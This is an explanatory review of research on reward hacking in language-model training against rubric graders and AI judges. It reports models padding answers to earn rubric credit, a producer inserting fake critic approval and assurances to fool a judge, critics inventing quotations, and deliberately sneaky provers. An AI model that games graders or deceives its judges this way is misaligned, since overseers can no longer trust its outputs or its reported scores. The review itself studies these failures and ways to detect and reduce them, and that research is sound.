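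When the model was trained against the weak grader, its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the grader's own scores kept rising. Running out of real improvements to make could explain the rising share, but it would not explain this fall. When the model was trained against the strong grader, its HealthBench score reached 31.6%.

On criteria that human experts had marked, the panel members scored only three to seven points better than the weak grader and about the same as the strong one. In training, the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong grader. A modest difference between graders on fixed answers can therefore become large in training.

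### Three ways to misread a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. One criterion in their rubrics requires an answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red-cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The table uses invented answers to show how a grader might misapply that criterion in each of these ways.

| Error | Answer that the grader wrongly accepts | Share of wrong credits |
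|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | "Plasma volume increases more than red-cell mass." | 36.0% |
| Treating an implied claim as stated | "A slightly low red-cell count is normal in pregnancy." | 34.6% |
| Accepting a related claim or the right topic | "The amount of blood in the body rises during pregnancy." | 29.4% |

The first answer leaves out the dilution. The second mentions a result of the dilution, and the grader infers the cause. The third is on the right subject but makes a different claim. Each answer may be true, but none contains everything the criterion requires.

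The graders had clear instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, so they broke the rule when they accepted a compound criterion that was only partly met. The strong grader made far fewer errors, but its mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also barely changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often instead of finding new ones. Language models sorted the errors into types, so the exact shares depend on how they classified them.

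### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even with the strong grader, training seemed to make the answers worse in ways the rubric didn't measure. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original and final medical models' answers to 500 questions. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the final model on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges were strong, so misreading the rubrics is unlikely to explain most of the conflict.

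The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters instead of 2,086. They covered more of each topic but contained more errors and padding.

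The instructions for judging without a rubric may partly explain the preference for the original model. Under them, the panel had to pay special attention to factual errors and mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Someone who wanted every possible cause of a symptom listed might weigh the answers differently. But the instructions can't explain all of the conflict unless a doctor would accept more false statements in exchange for more coverage.

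The conflict was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Mahmoud and colleagues link this to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, but the model never trained on those criteria, and the panel didn't see them when it gave these ratings. A simpler explanation is that the trained model's answers to these questions were shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

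### Criteria for what an answer should contain

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics gave too much weight to what an answer should contain and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as naming three symptoms, advising the reader to see a doctor or using plain language, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria against errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

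The imbalance arises because a physician can list the six things a good answer about chest pain should mention, but nobody can list every way an answer might be false or misleading. A general criterion against incorrect statements, like HealthBench's, covers them all, but only a grader that knows the medicine can apply it.

During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria against errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can easily earn these points by adding the same advice to consult a doctor to every answer.

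This evidence is correlational. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training, longer answers tended to meet more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was almost unrelated to meeting the other criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more claims, including more incorrect ones, but the proportion that were incorrect hardly changed. The model may have made more mistakes simply because it said more. To test whether the balance of the rubrics caused the longer answers, researchers would have to train models that differ only in how much weight their rubrics give to each kind of criterion.

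The closest thing to such a test gives little support to the simple fix of adding criteria that target common errors. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on full rubrics and another on rubrics without these "pitfall" criteria, and both scored 37.2% on a set of HealthBench questions. They suspect that the pitfall criteria, which a language model wrote, were poor, since writing good ones requires predicting the mistakes a model is likely to make. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to presence criteria, so it may not be the best test of a change meant to reduce errors.

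### Stronger graders and repaired rubrics

Replacing the weak grader with a stronger one is the most direct remedy, and it clearly helps. When GPT-5.4 alone rated the medical answers without rubrics, their overall rating fell by 2.26 points out of 7 after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, the ratings fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But no run ended with answers that the judges preferred overall to the original model's.

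Strong graders also cost more, and each training step needs many verdicts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimate that the stronger judge they used for testing cost 20 times as much as their training grader.

Developers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training begins. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that still earns full marks. For example, if a rubric only requires an answer to name Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. If a judge confirms the defect, another agent revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. In tests where one of two answers was known to be better, scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics generated directly by the same model. Training with the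 repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

This method turns some general requirements for accuracy into specific facts that a grader can look for, but it depends on the agents noticing the falsehood. The same model played both the attacker and the repairer, so if that model gets a medical fact wrong, the rubric would probably not include a check for the error.

### Adding criteria during training

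A rubric written in advance can't cover habits the model hasn't developed yet. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) therefore add criteria at every training step. For each question, they pair eight answers from the current model with eight from an earlier version. Another language model, o3-mini, looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria, about eight per question after removing duplicates.

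The paper also proves a bound on the error that missing criteria cause in training. If the true value of an answer is the weighted sum of all relevant criteria, then the error in the direction of each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the criteria the rubric omits, so adding a relevant criterion lowers the bound. The proof assumes that the grader applies every criterion correctly and that the added criteria are in fact relevant.

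That second assumption can fail, as one of their own examples shows. Someone asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks. One adds an unnecessary remark about calcium carbonate, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues treat the second remark as a good feature that the rubric overlooks. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a new criterion rewarding the remark would reward a false statement.

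The method did up to 8% better than training on fixed rubrics alone, in tests that included expert questions and public benchmarks. But Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the model change together, the criteria can drift from their original purpose, and the rubric and the model can reinforce each other's mistakes.

### Leaving criteria out at random

Rubric dropout, a method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, changes the reward without requiring anyone to write new criteria. Each training step leaves out a random part of the rubric and grades every answer to a given question on the same remaining criteria, so that the comparison stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized" then earns nothing for the summary on steps that omit this criterion.

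Dropout adds noise but doesn't, on average, change which answers the rubric favours. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage rests on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than it slows the learning of broad improvements, but they haven't shown that the method works this way.

GPT-4o-mini graded the models' answers during training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked their answers on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the medical model's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for models with 8 billion parameters.

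| Criteria left out | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average over steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best scores but slowed the later decline. With half the criteria left out, the science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

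Dropout works less well when criteria overlap. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and left out whole groups, which further raised the scores the stronger judge gave. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, did worse in medicine than leaving the rubric unchanged. It may have concentrated the reward on the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

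Stopping early would have helped more than dropout did. The science model without dropout scored 67.5% at its best, about ten points above the later average when half the criteria were left out. But the training grader's score keeps rising after that peak, so developers need another way to tell when to stop.

### Detecting reward hacking

Regular checks by a stronger judge can provide that sign, but they add expense. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as training teaches the model to follow the criteria unprompted. With the weak graders, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But this method compares the model's behaviour with the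 rubric, so it can't reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built CHERRL, a test for reward-hacking detectors. They add a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary grader's score whenever an answer contains a chosen feature, such as self-praise or a phrase of blessing. They record the original score and the bonus separately, so they can see when a model starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

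Self-praise also occurs without a deliberate bonus. Rezaei and colleagues mention earlier work in which models learned to write that their advice was the most relevant, and graders accepted the claim. In CHERRL, a model trained on health questions without a bonus improved from 42.8% to 47.4% on HealthBench, while one that earned a bonus for self-praise fell to 36.1%.

Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start later when the feature was rarer in good answers than in bad ones early in training, perhaps because learning to do the task well then discouraged the feature. In the two combinations without hacking, the model may have produced the feature too rarely to learn that it raised the reward.

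Wang and colleagues then tested an AI agent that reads the training records without seeing the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting and narrows down when the exploitation began. Its best version found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting step was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

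The agent doesn't correct the reward, and its success may not carry over to subtler errors. Blessings and self-praise are easy to see when you compare early and late answers, but an answer that leaves out half of a compound criterion contains no telltale phrase. To catch that omission, a detector would have to read the criterion more carefully than the grader did.

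## Training a model against a weaker judge, with and without a critic

In a simpler kind of training, the judge has no rubric listing what to look for. It gets only a question and the producer's solution, and its verdict on whether the final answer is right becomes the reward. Developers want to use this training for work that has no answer key, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents.

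Researchers test the method on mathematics, where answer keys exist. They hide the key from the judge and use it only to track how often the producer is right. They also keep the judge frozen while the producer learns. If the judge accepts more answers over time but the producer isn't right more often, the producer has learned to exploit the judge.

### Higher acceptance without better answers

Wang trained two small producers on school mathematics against eight frozen judges, in 12 pairings. In one pairing, between a producer with 0.5 billion parameters and a judge with 3 billion, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was right fell from 33% to 25%. This producer made no detectable gain when Wang rewarded right answers instead, so the judge doesn't explain the lack of improvement, but with that reward the producer's accuracy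 stayed roughly level. Under the judge that was fooled most, which had 1 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% and acceptance rose from 62% to 100%.

Most of the accepted wrong answers looked like ordinary solutions. In the one mentioned earlier, a producer with 1.5 billion parameters gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. The problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total if Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. Every step before the last sum was right, and the judge, which had 7 billion parameters, gave the solution a score of 0.82 out of 1. Wang's judges answered "Yes" or "No" straight away, so they could not write out the sum to check it.

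Accuracy on the training problems can hide the failure. It rose at first in 11 of the 12 pairings. But a model picks its words partly at random during training, while Wang's main test used only its most probable words. After 50 steps against the 3-billion judge, the small producer's accuracy on new problems had risen 13 points when it picked words partly at random, but only 0.4 points when it used its most probable words. It had become more consistent at giving the answers it already favoured, so the rise isn't evidence of new ability. It isn't a sign of hacking either, because the same thing happened early on when right answers were the reward.

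Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a wider gap in an experiment where one model both wrote the answers and judged them. Acceptance rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. When judges from three model families all had to approve an answer, they still accepted 55% of wrong answers in one run, up from 44% before the last round of training.

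Simple algebra limits how far a judge can overrate a producer. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *f* the judge's false positive rate and *m* its false negative rate. Then

acceptance − *a* = (1 − *a*)*f* − *am* ≤ 1 − *a*.

A judge can overrate a producer by at most the producer's error rate. In Zhou's experiment, the producer was right 84% of the time, so the limit was 16 points, and the judge overrated it by about 9. The limit rises as the producer's accuracy falls. Under the most badly fooled of Wang's judges, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, so the limit rose from 67 points to 98.

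### Paying a critic for rejections

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a team at Google DeepMind added a critic to this kind of training. The producer was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. The judge could solve about 66% of them by itself, and the producer began slightly below that level but soon passed it.

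Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The producer reasoned privately, then wrote a solution that the others could see.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read both and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
4. The producer's reward was the share of votes to accept, and the critic's was the share to reject.

If six of the eight votes were for accepting the answer, the producer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model played both parts with different instructions, so training improved the critic along with the producer. The critic is there to make the reward more accurate, and once training ends, developers keep only the producer's first answer.

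*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had earlier trained debaters on questions about stories, but it made them defend the wrong answer half the time and measured whether the judge became more accurate. In the DeepMind experiment, the producer chose its own answer, so training could make its answers better or worse.

The DeepMind team measured the judge's verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. With *a* right answers accepted, *b* wrong answers accepted, *c* right answers rejected and *d* wrong answers rejected, it is

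(*ad* − *bc*) / √[(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)].

The checker in the first worked example, whose false positive rate rose from 30% to 90% as the producer adapted, falls from 0.69 to 0.09.

Without a critic, the DeepMind judge's coefficient fell steadily while the reward rose. The producer's accuracy rose to a peak and then declined. With a critic, the coefficient held steady for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

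| Reward in training | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% | Held |
| Right answers | 77.3% | Held |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Peak accuracy rose by only two points, but the team considers it more important that accuracy did not decline, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

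The higher peak is fairly well supported, though less well than the paper's figure of 99.87% suggests. That calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which the team acknowledges makes the figure too high. The calculation pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and the comparison with right answers uses only one run.

It's harder to say how much of the stability comes from the critiques. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the size of each update to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the producer's solutions. These changes slow the producer's training, which would also delay hacking. Runs at the same training speed with and without a critic would separate the two effects.

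### What the producer and the critic learned

Without a critic, the producer learned to write fake comments from other participants into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained them 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the problem asks how many orders are possible for the remaining typing. The correct answer is 704, which includes cases where letter 9 has already been typed or arrives after some of the other remaining letters have been typed. The producer counted only the cases where letter 9 is typed first and each of letters 1 to 7 is either still in the pile or not, which gave 2⁷ = 128. Its solution also claimed that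 the critic "can't find flaws", although the critic took no part in this run, and ended with several assurances that the answer was correct. The judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

A real critic can expose this kind of mistake. On another problem, the producer needed three positive numbers that solve a cubic equation. It chose a borderline case and assumed the numbers existed. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real solution in that case, and the judge rejected the answer.

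Early in training, critics often conceded that a solution was right, but later they rarely did. Many late critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, but others quibbled over the wording of a problem, such as whether "numbers" included complex ones. The standard instructions told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, while a second version told it to present the strongest case against every solution. Training made the critic combative under both versions because the reward was the same.

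Rewards also overrode instructions to deceive. The team told the producer to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, and at first it mostly did. One solution contained the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Over training, the producer went back to solving the problems correctly and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. The team calls this a mild test, since deceptive habits learned through training might be harder to change than behavior that comes from a prompt.

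The model's skill at fooling the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. The gap between the reward on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the reward came from a judge than when it came from correct answers, and this contrast was larger when the model trained on a fifth of the problems. The team suggests that a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem needs somewhat different mathematics. If so, even a few exploitable problems in a large training set could be enough for a model to learn tricks that work on all of them.

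### Why the critic needed a word limit

The critic also needed a length limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. The DeepMind team reports that the producer's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects right and wrong answers alike, both earn the same reward, so the producer can't learn to prefer right answers.

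The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can fit its attack to the solution it has just read, while the producer has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. Sometimes the producer's solution is correct, and the critic then gets more reward for a false objection than for admitting that the solution is correct.

The remedy was to cap critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and take points off for longer ones. Training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Even under the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its catastrophic flaws.

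The cap also has a drawback, because a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain to someone who couldn't have found it. Competition problems usually have short solutions, but the most important objections to a large software project or a research argument might not fit in a short critique.

Two other experiments suggest that convincing a judge is a separate skill from finding the truth. When the team used the answer key to train the critic to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned reasonably well. When they rewarded it for getting the frozen judge to reach the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change once the judge had formed an initial view.

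Simpler remedies without a critic failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the producer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. A critic that didn't learn along with the producer did no better than having no critic, so the DeepMind team considers joint training essential. By contrast, Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work the team discusses, found that critiques helped but improving the critic added little. They approximated training with less compute by selecting the best of many answers. Selection can only pick from what a model already writes, so it may miss tricks that a producer develops over thousands of updates.

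### An extra round for a weaker judge

The DeepMind team also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Without a critic, the producer learned to exploit this judge even faster. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the producer reply slowed it further. With both, the producer trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the one trained against the standard judge with a single critique. The reply didn't help the standard judge, because its verdicts were already reliable without it.

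The arguments were poor. When arguing to the weakened judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that the producer had misread the question. When the producer could reply, it wrote in capitals and made accusations of its own. But the judge's short assessments then dealt more with the mathematics, possibly because a critic's bluff works less well when the producer can contradict it before the vote.

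This is encouraging for human oversight, because a person who can't solve the problem also depends heavily on what the debaters write. But the weakened judge is only a rough model of such a person, because it is the same language model allowed less reasoning, and it still has more mathematical knowledge than most people.

### When the critic misleads the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to the DeepMind team, the producer in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training.

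The two results are compatible because training depends on how answers score relative to one another. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones. The judge is then wrong about most right answers, but it still accepts them four times as often as wrong ones, so training still favors right answers. This could be acceptable to someone who wants only a better producer, but not to someone who also plans to rely on the judge's verdicts.

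The DeepMind team attributes the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, and before training their producer could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly. The team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap the producer by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). In the DeepMind experiment, both the producer and the critic still had mathematics to learn. On easy problems, a critic soon finds the few errors, and bluffing may then be the only way for it to increase its reward.

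This explanation is plausible but untested. The DeepMind team also used more capable models and trained all of their parameters. The cap on critiques may matter just as much, since the team's critic took over without it. A run on the easier problems with a 100-word cap would help show which difference is responsible.

### Training solutions that a small checker can follow

Another approach, called prover-verifier games, also trains the judge. A large model writes solutions and a much smaller one scores them. The large model is rewarded most for correct solutions that the small model scores highly when it plays a helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that the small model scores highly when it plays a "sneaky" one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*.

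After each round, the researchers train a new checker on right and wrong solutions from the producers so far, using the answer key. The next sneaky producer then has to find subtler errors. Unlike training against a frozen judge, this method lets the checker learn from its mistakes and works only where someone knows the right answers.

A model rewarded only for right answers can become hard to follow, which is the problem this training addresses. One such model began solving each problem several times over in a single solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were right. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reports that people given 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors judging this model's work as they did judging solutions from a less heavily trained model.

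Over successive rounds, the helpful producer became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and with fewer mistakes. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those it had written before training. The sneaky producer needed more training each round to fool the checker. Its errors also became harder for people to spot, although this last result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A small model can therefore stand in for a hurried person to some extent.

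The game worked when the checker's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the producer's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the resulting producers were weak. When the two models were the same size, the checker didn't become harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky producer can predict the mistakes of a checker very similar to itself, though they hadn't tuned the settings for every size.

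They also tried rewarding the producer only with the checker's score, the setup closest to the experiments with frozen judges. They ran each round until accuracy fell below 20%, then trained the next checker on the accumulated right and wrong solutions. In later rounds, accuracy generally took longer to collapse. But people found the resulting solutions no easier to judge, so a checker that is harder to fool doesn't by itself make a producer write clearly.

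The helpful producer wrote clear solutions but was less accurate than the model rewarded only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax" and suggest dividing the work. Kim and Lee (2026) develop that idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train one model to solve problems, then train a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weaker checker can follow, so the solver doesn't have to give up accuracy to be clear.

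### The gap or the judge

Researchers disagree about whether how quickly a producer hacks its judge depends mainly on the gap in ability between the two or on the quality of the judge itself. If the gap matters most, developers will need a better judge for every better producer, but if the judge's quality matters most, a good judge could remain useful for several generations of producers.

The gap account draws on Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models play four games in which one side tries to evade oversight and the other tries to stop it, and they rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. An overseer with a score of *G* beats an opponent with a score of *H* with probability

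1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

so one that is 400 points behind wins 9% of the time. The researchers then fitted lines to show how each side's score in a game rises with a model's general ability.

They used these lines to estimate how well a trusted model could oversee one whose general ability is 400 points higher, with intermediate models overseeing each other if that helps. The estimated chance of success was 9.4% in a simulated escape from a laboratory, 10.0% for finding hidden faults in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge picking a side at random is right half the time.

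The debate game doesn't support the gap account very well either. The judge's score rose with its general ability, but the debaters' scores didn't rise with theirs, so the outcome depended on the judge. In the code game, by contrast, the side hiding faults gained more from greater ability than the side looking for them. Engels and colleagues only prompted their models and never trained one against an overseer, so their results are weak evidence of how fast hacking develops.

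The DeepMind team writes that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the producer). Their evidence is that the weakened judge failed sooner. But they kept the same producer, so weakening the judge both lowered its quality and widened the gap between it and the producer, and either change could have caused the earlier failure.

To distinguish between the accounts, Wang compared pairings in which the better judge had the smaller lead over its producer. The gap account predicts that the judge with the larger lead will resist wrong answers for at least as long. Wang measured how much of its initial resistance each judge lost. For example, a judge that rejected 80% of wrong answers before training and later rejects 40% has lost half its resistance.

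| Producer and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's size relative to producer | Chance that the judge scores a right answer above a wrong one | Steps until it lost 30% of its resistance | Average loss in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 3 | 6.3 times | 84% | 17 | 82% |
| 1.5 and 7 | 4.9 times | 87% | 45 | 41% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 3.1 times | 74% | 14 | 98% |
| 1.5 and 3 | 2.0 times | 81% | 23 | 65% |

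In the first two rows, and again in the last two, the judge with the larger lead lost resistance sooner and lost more of it. Changing the producer but not the judge made less difference. The 7-billion-parameter judge lost 30% of its resistance after 49 steps against the smaller producer and after 45 against the larger one.

Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right from wrong before training lost less of their resistance. The loss was less strongly related to the gap, but with so few pairings this difference could be due to chance. Judges of similar size had very different losses. Against the same producer, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different family, lost 37%, 67% and 85% of their resistance.

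Wang's evidence favours the judge account, but only where the judge is at least as able as the producer. One judge was smaller than its producer but solved about as many problems (58.5% compared with 61%). The gap account is mainly about clearly weaker judges, and nobody has yet tested such judges while varying the gap and the judge's quality separately. Wang's models were also very small, and the judges couldn't reason before voting, whereas the standard DeepMind judge could.

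Zhou points to another factor, whether the judge forms its own answer before relying on the producer's. Telling the judge to recompute the solution barely helped, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, even though it could see the producer's solution throughout. Using such verdicts as the reward kept the false positive rate at zero throughout training.

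The reason is that such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake. But in Zhou's experiment, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the producer got wrong, because only the producer had to answer without reasoning. A judge that could solve few of the problems would also accept few wrong answers under this rule, but it would reject most of the right ones, since it can accept only answers it has found itself.
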